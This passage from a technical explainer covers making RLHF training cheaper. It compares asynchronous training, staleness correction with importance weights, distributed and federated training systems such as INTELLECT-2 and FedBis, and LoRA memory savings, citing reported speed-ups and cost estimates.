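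Before each step, the system chooses the number of workers by weighing predicted time against predicted cost, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The default weights are 0.7 for time and 0.3 for cost. Adding workers can lower both if it shortens a long stage enough, but beyond that point, going faster raises the cost.

Savings in time and savings in paid processor use therefore have to be considered separately. In the table, the time reductions for *RLHFless* are derived from its reported speed-ups, and the GPU-seconds figure in the first row assumes a fixed set of processors.

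| Test | Reduction in time | Reduction in GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 8 billion weights, H100s | 27% | 27% |
| *RLHFless*, 3 to 7 billion weights, 16 L40S processors, best results | 26% | 44.8% |
| *RLHFless*, larger models on a simulated H100 cluster, average | 19% | 38.7% |

The two best results for *RLHFless* are separate maxima and may come from different runs. Its workloads were maths, science and coding problems, and the simulation covered only generation.

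*RLHFless* measures GPU-seconds in use, so none of these figures is an actual bill. Its physical tests ran on two Amazon machines with eight processors each, which customers normally rent whole. The 44.8% reduction saves money only if the provider charges by the second for single processors, at a rate not much above the ordinary one, or if another job can use the released processors immediately. A team with its own cluster and no other work for it would save only time.

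## Running generation and training at the same time

Developers who give generation its own processors, as OpenRLHF does, can use the best software for each task, but the two groups of processors then take turns. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, timed a run of this kind, which trained a chatbot with 8 billion weights on eight H100 processors. One processor generated responses and seven trained the policy. Each turn of the loop took 54 seconds:

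- From 0 to 21 seconds, one processor wrote a batch of responses while seven waited.
- From 21 to 54 seconds, the seven updated the policy while the first one waited.

The waiting adds up to 7 × 21 + 33 = 180 of 432 GPU-seconds, or 42%. Neither group could start earlier, because the update required the finished responses and the next responses required the updated policy.

Asynchronous training drops the second requirement. The generating processor keeps writing with the weights it has, while the others learn from the batch before:

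1. Version 0 of the policy writes batch A.
2. The trainer learns from batch A and produces version 1. Meanwhile, version 0 writes batch B.
3. The trainer learns from batch B and produces version 2. Meanwhile, version 1 writes batch C.
4. The trainer learns from batch C and produces version 3. Meanwhile, version 2 writes batch D.

If generation takes $g$ seconds and training takes $t$, each turn now lasts $\max(g,t)$ seconds instead of $g+t$. In the chatbot run, that would cut each turn from 54 seconds to 33 and reduce waiting to 12 of 264 GPU-seconds. The saving is greatest, at half the time, when the two stages take equally long.

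The drawback is that the policy learns from responses it would now write slightly differently. A batch's staleness is the number of updates the policy has had since generating it. Version 1 learns from batch B, which version 0 wrote, so batch B has a staleness of 1. Staleness rises if batches queue up or if new weights reach the generator late, which can happen when the machines are far apart. Researchers call training on-policy when staleness is zero and off-policy otherwise.

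### Correcting for an outdated policy

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. The old policy chose each half the time, and the current policy chooses the good one 80% of the time. Among 100 old responses, about 50 are good, so their average reward is 0.5, although the current policy would earn 0.8. Importance weights, which PPO computes for single tokens, can correct this. For a whole response, the weight that multiplies its contribution is

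$$w = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\mu$ the one that wrote the response. The good responses get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the bad ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted average is (50 × 1.6 × 1 + 50 × 0.4 × 0)/100 = 0.8, as it should be. The same weights correct the gradient.

The correction is right on average, but it can be far off in a single batch. Suppose the old policy wrote the good response 1% of the time and the current one writes it 20% of the time, so the response gets a weight of 20. In a batch of 100 old responses, there is a 37% chance that none are good, which makes the estimated reward 0. There is another 37% chance that exactly one is good, which gives the correct estimate of 0.2, and a 26% chance that two or more are, which gives at least 0.4. In most batches, training therefore pushes the policy towards the good response too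 strongly or not at all.

Long responses are more likely to have extreme weights because a response's weight is the product of its token ratios. If each of 200 tokens is 2% more probable under the current policy than under the old one, the response's weight is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52.

Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, a system for asynchronous training, measure the resulting loss of information by the effective sample size:

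$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals 1 when all $N$ weights are the same. It falls to 0.18 if seven of eight responses have a weight of 0.2 and the eighth has a weight of 6.6, so the eight responses are worth about one and a half fresh ones.

A common remedy is to cap the weights, as Piché and colleagues do at 5. A lower cap makes updates less noisy but also less accurate, because capped responses no longer get their true weight. Using different software or number formats for generation and training can also push the weights away from 1, even when staleness is zero.

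### How much staleness preference training tolerates

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a standard RLHF task in which a model summarises Reddit posts. The dataset includes pairs of summaries in which people marked the better one. The researchers replaced those labels with ones from a reward model with 6.7 billion weights, which they treated as the true standard of quality. They then trained a smaller reward model on the new labels and used it to train the policy. They could use the larger model to check any summary without asking people again.

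They measured how often the large reward model scored the policy's summary higher than a human-written one. They also measured drift, meaning how improbable the new summaries were under the starting model.

To vary staleness, they had the policy generate $N$ small batches of 512 responses each at once, then made one update per batch. The first update had a staleness of 0 and the last had $N-1$. Each run made 256 updates, so with $N = 64$ the policy generated fresh responses only four times.

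The amount of staleness that training tolerated depended on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | How it learns | Effect of staleness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | compares the reward with a critic's estimate | best at $N=1$, nearly as good at $N=2$, much worse at higher values |
| RLOO | compares the reward with that of another response to the same prompt | much worse at higher values |
| Best-of-2 | imitates the better of two responses | much worse at higher values |
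| Online DPO | raises the better of two responses and lowers the worse | keeps most of its performance up to $N=16$, and is the only one to learn a reasonable amount at $N=64$ |

Online DPO is an online form of direct preference optimisation. The policy writes two responses, the reward model picks the better one, $y^+$, and training maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

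The formula compares the policy with the reference model and doesn't involve the version of the policy that generated the responses, so it needs no importance weights. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the original DPO was designed for responses generated in advance. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the robustness comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one, since Best-of-2 also draws two responses per prompt but lacks this contrast.

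For PPO, staleness slowed learning without changing the trade-off between win rate and drift. A longer run might therefore recover the lost quality, but it would use up some of the time saved.

Without importance weights, RLOO's performance dropped to zero at $N=16$. It stayed much higher in a version that used both the weights and PPO's clipping.

Larger policies trained with online DPO also tolerated staleness better. The 410-million-weight policy ended far from the best result at $N=16$ and $N=32$, while the 2.8-billion-weight policy came close to it even at $N=64$. A larger reward model reduced overoptimisation but did not make training more tolerant of staleness.

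### What one step of staleness saved

Noukhovitch and colleagues kept staleness at 1 in their asynchronous runs. On the summarisation task, a policy of 2.8 billion weights reached the same win rate and drift as in synchronous training, and trained 25% faster on four A100s. Part of that speedup comes from better software, because the synchronous run generated text with a slow training library while the asynchronous run used vLLM, a fast generation program. In a separate test with a 7-billion-weight model, vLLM was 12 times as fast.

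The chatbot experiment is a fairer comparison, because both versions used vLLM on one processor and trained on seven. The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 human-written demonstrations. They then fitted a reward model to GPT-4o's choices between responses, rather than people's, and trained the chatbot on 100,000 responses. GPT-4o also compared the finished chatbots' answers with human-written ones. The researchers ran another test on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a verifiable reward instead of a learned one.

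| Experiment | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Reduction in time | Final score, synchronous and asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO, main result | 230 minutes | 142 minutes | 38% | 57.2% and 57.2% of comparisons won |
| Chatbot, online DPO, in the comparison with PPO | 213 minutes | 154 minutes | 28% | 57.2% and 57.2% of comparisons won |
| Chatbot, PPO | 507 minutes | 446 minutes | 12% | 53.0% and 52.6% of comparisons won |
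| GSM8K, online DPO | 218 minutes | 129 minutes | 41% | 52.2% and 52.6% of problems solved |

The chatbot run took 38% less time and the maths run took 41% less. The paper describes them as 38% and 68% faster, but the first figure is a reduction in time and the second is an increase in speed.

The 28% figure for the chatbot is probably the more reliable of the two. In the asynchronous run, generation took 26 seconds per turn and training took 39, both longer than when they ran alternately. At 39 seconds per turn, the 233 turns took about 151 minutes, compared with an ideal of 128. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time spent transferring weights and to Python's restriction to running one thread at a time. GPU-hours fell by the same percentage as the running time.

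Overlapping the two stages still leaves idle time if one takes longer. In the summarisation run with 2.8 billion weights, training took twice as long as generation, so the generating processor was idle half the time. The researchers used that time to write four responses per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and worst. The larger gap in reward gave a clearer signal, so they could halve the number of updates. This run reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous run.

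Generation can also be the slower stage, such as when scoring a response requires human labelling or an external checking program. The trainer can then make two or three updates on each batch. For the two smaller models, this raised the win rate for a given number of responses. However, both ways of using idle time increased drift, and a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses used to train that reward model.

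One-step asynchronous training has since entered practical use. The Allen Institute's open-instruct library includes it, and the developers of Tülu 3 used it.

### Where the gains at large scale come from

*LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that trained models with up to 405 billion weights asynchronously on 1,024 H100s. The paper compares it with a synchronous system in which all processors generated responses and then all trained. Both systems used the same fast software, the same number of processors and 2,048 responses per step. The task was mathematics with a verifiable reward.

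| Weights | Set-up | Processors per copy: training, generation | Seconds per step | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | synchronous | 8, 8 | 22.5 | 1 |
| 8 billion | asynchronous | 8, 8 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | asynchronous | 8, 1 | 8.9 | 2.5 |
| 70 billion | synchronous | 8, 8 | 82.3 | 1 |
| 70 billion | asynchronous | 8, 8 | 26.2 | 3.1 |
| 70 billion | asynchronous, 8-bit generation | 8, 4 | 20.7 | 4.0 |
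| 405 billion | synchronous | 64, 64 | 635.8 | 1 |
| 405 billion | asynchronous | 32, 32 | 240.8 | 2.6 |
| 405 billion | asynchronous | 16, 16 | 100.5 | 6.3 |
| 405 billion | asynchronous, 8-bit generation | 16, 8 | 59.5 | 10.7 |

Most of the 10.7-fold speed-up comes from splitting the model less finely and generating more responses at once. The efficiency analysis by Wu and colleagues helps explain why. Let $B$ be the number of responses, $G$ the number of processors, $m$ the number that share one copy of the model, and $\eta_t$ and $\eta_g$ the time one copy takes per response for training and generation. The synchronous step takes

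$$T_{\text{sync}} = \frac{B}{G}\, m\,(\eta_t + \eta_g).$$

In the asynchronous system, a share $\theta$ of the processors trains, with $m_t$ of them to a copy, and the rest generate, with $m_g$ to a copy. The two stages take

$$T_{\text{train}} = \frac{B\, m_t\, \eta_t}{\theta\, G}, \qquad T_{\text{gen}} = \frac{B\, m_g\, \eta_g}{(1-\theta)\, G},$$

and the step lasts as long as the slower one.

If only the schedule changes, so that $m_t = m_g = m$, the asynchronous step takes exactly as long as the synchronous one with the best choice of $\theta$. For example, suppose 100 processors spend 10 seconds generating and then 10 seconds training. If 50 processors do each job at the same time instead, each job takes 20 seconds, so the step still takes 20 seconds.

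In this model, overlapping generation and training saves time only if processors would otherwise wait, as in the chatbot run. The advantage over a system that shares all its processors comes from memory. Each group stores only what it needs, so each copy fits on fewer processors and can handle larger batches. Asynchronous training can also fill the time spent waiting for a few long responses, a benefit the formulas leave out.

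When training and generation run on separate groups of GPUs, the updated weights must reach the generators quickly. LlamaRL sent the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in 1.15 seconds, compared with 112 seconds for OpenRLHF. LlamaRL took 2.31 seconds for a 405-billion-parameter model.

LlamaRL caps each token's importance weight to keep training stable, and its developers found that caps between 2 and 10 generally worked well. Without any correction, models with 8 and 70 billion weights were sometimes unstable when trained on more varied data. With correction, asynchronous training matched the synchronous system on two maths tests. The developers compared quality only at 8 billion weights, so they did not show whether quality also held at 70 and 405 billion, where they reported speed-ups.

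### Changing the weights in mid-response

In a basic asynchronous system, the generator finishes a batch before it loads new weights, so one long response can still delay everything. PipelineRL briefly pauses generation after each update, loads the new weights and continues the unfinished responses. Whenever a response finishes, it starts on a new prompt, which keeps the generating processors busy.

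When the policy is updated during generation, a single response may contain tokens from several versions of it, with the earliest tokens the most out of date. Piché and colleagues calculate the maximum staleness, measured in updates, by dividing the longest response time by the time per update and rounding up. If a response takes 60 seconds and an update takes 10, the first token is six updates out of date by the time the policy trains on it. Doubling the number of processors doubles that staleness, so adding hardware eventually makes each response less useful.

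They express this trade-off as

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta S} \times \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta t},$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $S$ the number of responses processed and $t$ the time. Asynchronous training raises the second factor and may lower the first. A system that processes twice as many responses per second but learns 40% less from each would make only 1.2 times the progress.

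In their experiment, the first factor barely fell and the second roughly doubled. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on 17,000 maths problems with a verifiable reward, using 48 H100s for generation and 80 for training. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per round of generation. The conventional system diverged at 64 updates per round. PipelineRL had a higher maximum staleness than any conventional run, but its effective sample size was close to that of a conventional run with eight updates per round, probably because only the earliest tokens were that stale.

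The factor of two is partly an estimate, because the researchers simulated the conventional system inside PipelineRL, measured parts of it on fewer processors and adjusted the result for 128.

A much larger study supports the general finding. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods, mostly on a model of 8 billion weights and maths problems with verifiable rewards. They fitted the share of held-out problems solved, $R_C$, after $C$ GPU-hours to the curve

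$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches, and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computing needed for half the total gain. A higher $B$ makes the curve steeper. For example, a run needs 4.3 times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ to achieve 90% of the total gain if $B$ is 1.5, and 3 times if $B$ is 2.

PipelineRL had a similar ceiling to the more common method, which generates several batches and then updates on each in turn. Its $B$ was considerably higher, so it reached a given score with less computing. Khatri and colleagues attribute this to less idle time. They also limited how many updates the trainer could get ahead of the generators, and a limit of 8 worked best.

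### When old responses make training unstable

The OPPO paper, which describes a system for PPO-based RLHF, reports that a staleness of 5 slowed convergence and lowered quality. This agrees with the PPO results on the summarisation task. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the limit of 8, since Khatri and colleagues used different losses and verifiable rewards.

OPPO overlaps scoring with generation, so the reward model can start processing a response while the policy is still generating it. This adds no staleness, but overlapping two stages can't save more time than the shorter stage takes. If scoring takes 10% of a run, overlapping all of it with generation makes the run 1.11 times as fast.

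Periodic Asynchrony also overlaps generation with training and is claimed to stay strictly on-policy. In principle, a trainer can do this by computing gradients for the first finished responses while the generator writes the rest, and updating the weights only when the whole batch is done. All the responses then come from the policy being updated. The longest response still delays the update, so this arrangement loses some of PipelineRL's speed.

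Researchers have also tried to make training safe at much higher staleness. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, and GRPO on maths, reasoning and tool-use tasks. As responses got older, a few acquired very large importance weights and dominated the updates. A collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted the growing noise in the updates, and earlier stabilisation methods mostly failed to prevent this noise.

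Their method, variance-controlled policy optimisation (VCPO), lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, so an update that depends on one or two responses moves the policy only a little. It also changes the baseline, the value subtracted from each reward to measure whether a response did better than expected. GRPO uses the group's average reward, whereas VCPO computes the baseline that gives the least noisy update for the current weights. This needs no critic and little extra computing. On maths and general reasoning, training stayed stable even when responses were 128 steps old.

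An algorithm designed to learn from old responses may avoid some of these problems. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO on competition maths and programming while needing fewer responses. Researchers are still studying instability in the standard algorithms. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) looks for patterns in these failures, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (October 2026) combines a technique called group-mass capping with an analysis of the conditions under which training settles, or converges.

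### From checked answers to learned rewards

LlamaRL and PipelineRL achieved the largest speed-ups in training with verifiable rewards. Much of the speed-up should carry over to RLHF, because processors generate text and compute gradients in the same way whatever the source of the reward. It may be smaller in RLHF, though, because a reward model needs additional memory and time, and conversational responses are shorter. Noukhovitch and colleagues also suggest that asynchronous training may suit reasoning tasks better, because those tasks need no reward model.

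The limits on staleness are less likely to carry over to RLHF. A learned reward model can make more mistakes as the policy drifts, whereas a program that checks a sum gives the right reward however much the policy has changed. Khatri and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which would be risky in RLHF. Their limit of 8 is a reasonable starting point for experiments with a learned reward, but a team would also have to track drift and check the responses with a measure other than the reward model's score.

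Evidence from preference tasks is strongest for a staleness of 1, where both online DPO and PPO lost little or no quality. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) suggests training may tolerate more staleness. It uses an objective suited to off-policy data and reports a better trade-off between win rate and drift on TL;DR than online DPO achieved at varying levels of staleness. On maths problems, its method was 1.5 times as fast as the asynchronous DPO of Noukhovitch and colleagues, and its accuracy was 1.8% higher.

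Human judges could still notice differences that these tests missed. In their summarisation and chatbot experiments, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the large reward model and GPT-4o for the final evaluations and did not ask people to compare the synchronous and asynchronous models.

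## Training across distant machines and separate data holders

Once a policy can learn from slightly outdated responses, the machines that generate them no longer need to be near the trainer. They can be in another country where processors are cheaper or idle, as long as new weights reach them soon enough. In RLHF, "distributed learning" can also mean training in which people keep their own preference labels and share only model updates.

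### What has to cross the network

In ordinary pretraining, the machines must combine their gradients before each update. For a model with 32 billion weights, the gradients take up 128 GB at 4 bytes per weight. Sending them once over a 1 gigabit-per-second link takes about 17 minutes, and pretraining needs many thousands of updates.

Reinforcement learning needs much less communication between machines, because each generating machine works alone and sends back only text. A batch of 4,096 responses, each 5,000 tokens long at about 4 bytes per token, comes to about 82 MB, which the same link carries in under a second.

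The heavy traffic runs from the trainer to the generators. A policy with 32 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 64 GB, or 512 gigabits. One copy therefore takes

$$\frac{512}{1} = 512 \text{ seconds} \approx 8.5 \text{ minutes}$$

at 1 gigabit per second, and about 85 minutes at 100 megabits per second. A trainer that sent separate copies to ten machines over a single 1-gigabit link would also need 85 minutes. With asynchronous training, a slow transfer makes the responses staler but doesn't have to stop the run.

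### INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe the first large run of this kind, organised by the company Prime Intellect. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, and trained it for two weeks with help from volunteers around the world. Three groups of machines shared the work:

- Contributors' machines, from consumer graphics cards to full H100 servers, generated responses and computed their rewards.
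- Trusted validators checked the contributors' work.
- A trusted central cluster trained the policy with GRPO and published new weights.

Only generation was spread around the world, but it used about 4.5 times as much computing as training did.

The weights travelled through SHARDCAST, a network of relay servers. The trainer cuts each new version into pieces, and contributors can start downloading the first pieces before the relays have received the last. Contributors pick relays at random so that they don't all use the fastest one, but they favour relays with high bandwidth and few failures. Each contributor then checks the assembled file against a checksum from the trainer. A broadcast of 62 GB took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second.

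Contributors might cheat, for example by running a smaller model to save money. A method called TOPLOC guards against this. Every 32 tokens, the contributor's software records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state. A validator feeds the finished text through the correct model in a single pass and compares the fingerprints. Checking the text this way is up to 100 times as fast as generating it, and recording the fingerprints slows generation by about 1%. The comparison tolerates the small differences that arise from using different types of processor but catches altered or quantised models.

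Other checks target cheating that the fingerprints could miss. The system assigns prompts by a fixed formula, so contributors can't pick easy ones. It rejects a response that stops early unless the model gave the end marker a probability above 10%. Validators check a random sample of submitted files, and the system penalises and expels contributors whose work fails.

The run allowed a delay of two steps between generating responses and training on them. In the experiment with shorter responses, sending the weights took 14 minutes and collecting a checked batch took another 22, for a total of 36. A training step took about 22 minutes, so the batch arrived within two steps but not within one. With longer responses, sending and collecting took 43 minutes, while two training steps took 42. Each step updated the policy eight times, so a two-step delay meant training on responses from a policy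 at least 16 updates old.

The evidence on whether such delays do harm is mixed. In a preliminary test with a policy of 1.5 billion weights, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards rose just as fast with a four-step delay as in synchronous training. In *AuroraRL*, another system for distant machines, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested finished models of 4 billion weights on separate maths problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the score was 72.8% when the delay was limited to one step, 67.4% with a limit of two and 63.0% with a limit of four.

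Training a model with 32 billion weights was also unstable. PPO's clipping, which GRPO shares, sets no upper limit on a token's probability ratio when the token's advantage is negative, so a ratio of 100 can produce an update 100 times the normal size. Jaghouar and colleagues capped these ratios at 4 and set a tight limit on the size of the gradients. This delayed the collapses they had seen in tests but did not rule them out.

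The finished model was only slightly better than the one they started from:

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, maths | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, maths | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

QwQ-32B had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. Jaghouar and colleagues did not run the same recipe on a central cluster, so the effect of distributed training on model quality at this size is unknown.

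All of INTELLECT-2's rewards were verifiable. Programs checked the answers to 259,000 maths problems and 26,000 programming tasks, and whether responses had the requested length. INTELLECT-2 is therefore evidence for distributed reinforcement learning but not for distributed collection of human judgements. In RLHF, contributors would also have to run the reward model or send their text to a central machine for scoring.

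### Sending only the weights that change

Later systems greatly reduce the traffic by exploiting a side effect of rounding. The generators use a 2-byte version of the weights, in a format called bfloat16, rather than the trainer's more precise master copy. A weight in the 2-byte version changes only when the master copy moves by roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, which is about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. At the low learning rates common in reinforcement learning, one update moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 13 updates in the same direction to change the 2-byte version.

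In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They found that about 99% of the 2-byte weights stayed the same from one update to the next, and over 98% stayed the same across eight updates. Their trainer sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. For a model of 7 billion weights, this cuts the transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the generators still get exactly the right weights. A similar hundredfold cut for the 32-billion-weight policy would shorten the 85-minute transfer to about 51 seconds.

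Ruan and colleagues measured this saving in practice by training in the United States and generating in Canada, over a link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. For a policy of 8 billion weights, sending all the weights took about 200 seconds per step, and sending only the changes took 2.9 seconds. Five training steps took 5 minutes instead of 16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) extends the approach to models of up to 671 billion weights and reports no visible difference in reward over 500 steps.

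Miahi and Belilovsky used verifiable rewards, as did Ruan and colleagues. But the effect depends on the number format and the learning rate, not on the source of the reward, and a higher learning rate would weaken it. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite earlier work that reported a similar pattern in RLHF with PPO.

Training itself can also be spread over distant sites. In DiLoCo, a method from pretraining, each site makes several updates alone, then exchanges only the total change. Miahi and Belilovsky applied DiLoCo to reinforcement learning and again left out changes too small to affect the 2-byte weights. With eight updates between exchanges, each site sent 1.77 GB instead of 30.5 GB for a model of 7 billion weights, and the model matched ordinary DiLoCo on maths problems.

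### What distance saves in money

Jaghouar and colleagues give no cost for INTELLECT-2. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe its successor in *INTELLECT-3*. The model has 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Prime Intellect trained it on 512 H200 data-centre GPUs, so its success is better evidence for the company's asynchronous software than for volunteers' hardware. According to Ruan and colleagues, the software company Cursor trained Composer 2, a coding model with about a trillion weights, across three regions with GPUs and four with ordinary processors, because no single region could host the whole job.

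Cost estimates against a central cluster exist for two research systems. For one of them, *ECHO-2*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a policy of 8 billion weights on maths problems with verifiable rewards. The central version used eight A100s at $3.06 each per hour. ECHO-2 kept four A100s for training and moved generation to RTX 5090s, consumer cards rented at $0.35 each per hour. Each step took 8 to 9% longer, but reaching a given accuracy cost 33 to 36% less.

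The bill depends on how many cards the trainer needs to stay busy. Song and colleagues calculate this from

$$\kappa\, T_{\text{train}} \;\ge\; T_{\text{send}} + \frac{\kappa R}{\mu},$$

where $T_{\text{train}}$ is the time per training step, $T_{\text{send}}$ the time to deliver new weights, $R$ the number of responses per step, $\mu$ the rate at which the cards together generate responses, and $\kappa$ the number of steps between deliveries. Suppose a step takes 20 minutes and needs 4,096 responses, and delivery takes 14 minutes. With new weights after every step, the cards have 6 minutes to generate the batch and must produce 683 responses per minute. With new weights after every second step, they have 26 minutes for two batches and need only 315 per minute. Accepting more staleness therefore reduces the hardware needed by more than half. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to that of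 synchronous training with a staleness limit of up to 6, but training became unstable at 11.

Ruan and colleagues also used GRPO with verifiable rewards, and compared rented H100s and A100s from different providers with a reserved H100 cluster. The estimates from both systems are:

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 8 billion weights, against a central cluster | 33 to 36% for equal accuracy |
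| Song and colleagues, 32 billion weights, against ten H100s generating on a fast local network | 4.6% for the whole run |
| Ruan and colleagues, 8 billion weights, against a central cluster | 17% per token |
| Ruan and colleagues, 14 billion weights, against a central cluster | 37% per token |

The larger savings depend partly on the choice of baseline. In the 14-billion-weight comparison, the distributed hardware was equivalent to 12 H100s, but Ruan and colleagues priced the central cluster at 16 because it came in blocks of eight. If the cluster is priced at 12, the saving falls to about 16%. Song and colleagues used Google's price for the A100, which is higher than the 2.49 dollars per hour that Ruan and colleagues list for the newer H100 from a smaller provider. A cheaper central cluster would reduce Song and colleagues' saving too. At 32 billion weights, they compared 76 distant consumer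 cards with a system that already separated generation from training. The distant cards saved little, although the comparison gave the other system an idealised network.

None of these papers compares actual bills. Song and colleagues multiplied measured times by rental prices and limited the bandwidth artificially to imitate distant connections. Ruan and colleagues estimated the central cluster's speed without running it, by replacing the transfer times in their own records. The flexibility of short rentals may be worth more to a small team than either saving. If a provider rents a cluster only by the week, a team running a 48-hour experiment pays for 3.5 times the hours it uses.

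### Leaving the labels with their owners

Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains a copy on private data and sends back the updated weights, which a server averages. In federated RLHF, the private data are preference labels. The aim is to protect privacy, since a person's prompts and choices can reveal a lot about them.

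Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, propose an algorithm called FedBis. In place of a reward model that scores single responses, it trains a selector, a small language model that reads two responses and answers "A" or "B". It works as follows:

1. Each client asks a model questions, receives two responses to each, and marks the better one. These labels stay on the client's device.
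2. The server sends the current selector to a few randomly chosen clients.
3. Each of them trains it on their own labels, reading every pair in both orders so that position doesn't matter.
4. The clients return their updated selectors, and the server combines them into a new one:

$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \frac{M}{A} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{A}} p_m\, \phi_m.$$

5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the server generates pairs of responses to its own prompts, has the selector choose between them, and trains the policy on those choices with DPO.

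Here $M$ is the number of clients, $\mathcal{A}$ the chosen group of $A$ clients, $\phi_m$ the selector from client $m$, and $p_m$ that client's weight. If all 53 clients count equally and five take part, each of the five selectors gets a weight of (53/5) × (1/53), or one fifth. The weights that clients return may reveal something about their preferences, so Wu and colleagues recommend secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the combined result.

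FedBis was tested in simulation on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. The dataset records who made each choice, so its 92,858 comparisons could be split among 53 simulated clients, one for each original labeller. One labeller had made 12,985 comparisons and another only one. Training ran for 500 rounds, with five clients per round and 30 batches of 32 examples per client. This totals 2.4 million examples, including repeats, all drawn from the same comparisons.

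A language model called Auto-J then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. With a selector of only 0.5 billion weights, the win rate of a 2-billion-weight policy rose from 67.3% to 86.7%, and that of a 7-billion-weight policy from 76.8% to 89.6%. A variant called FedBiscuit groups clients with similar preferences, trains a selector for each group and combines the selectors' votes. FedBiscuit often did worse on summaries, where the labellers had met regularly to agree on standards, but it had the best result for the larger policy on more varied questions.

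The experiment used every label that a central RLHF run on the same dataset would have used. Wu and colleagues did not train a selector on the pooled labels for comparison, or test FedBis with fewer labels. They note that differences between clients can make federated training slower than central training, so it may need more computing.

*FedRLHF* (2024) compares federated training with central training on pooled data. Five clients each trained a policy on their own share of a dataset for five rounds, and after about 1,500 samples the federated version earned more reward than the central one. But the researchers simulated the human feedback, so the result doesn't show that real people would need to give fewer judgements.

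Federated RLHF could still make labels cheaper. People may compare responses without pay while using an assistant, and some may agree to do so only because their data stay on their own devices. Wu and colleagues used existing labels from a public dataset, so they measured neither effect.

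## Training fewer weights and holding fewer models in memory

Sending only a large policy's changed weights reduces data transfer, but the trainer still has to store and update the whole policy. Four models of 7 billion weights each take up 252 GB, of which 224 GB is for the two models in training, the policy and the critic. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory these two need by freezing their original weights and training a small number of additional ones.

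### How LoRA works

A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then $B$ is 4,096 × $r$ and $A$ is $r$ × 4,096, where $r$ is the rank, which developers choose. $W$ contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. At rank 1 they contain 8,192, and every row of the product $BA$ is a multiple of the same row. A low rank therefore limits the patterns of change that training can produce, though not how large the change is.

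$B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. Most implementations multiply $BA$ by a constant divided by $r$, which lets one learning rate suit different ranks. After training, developers can add $BA$ to $W$ so that the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

For a Llama model of 7 billion weights, rank-16 adapters on all seven large matrices in every layer have about 40 million weights in total. At 16 bytes per weight, the adapters need 0.64 GB, while the frozen weights need 14 GB. The policy and the critic therefore take up 14.64 GB each instead of 112 GB. With 14 GB each for the reference model and the reward model, the total falls from 252 GB to about 57 GB, which fits on one 80 GB processor.

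### One frozen model in four roles

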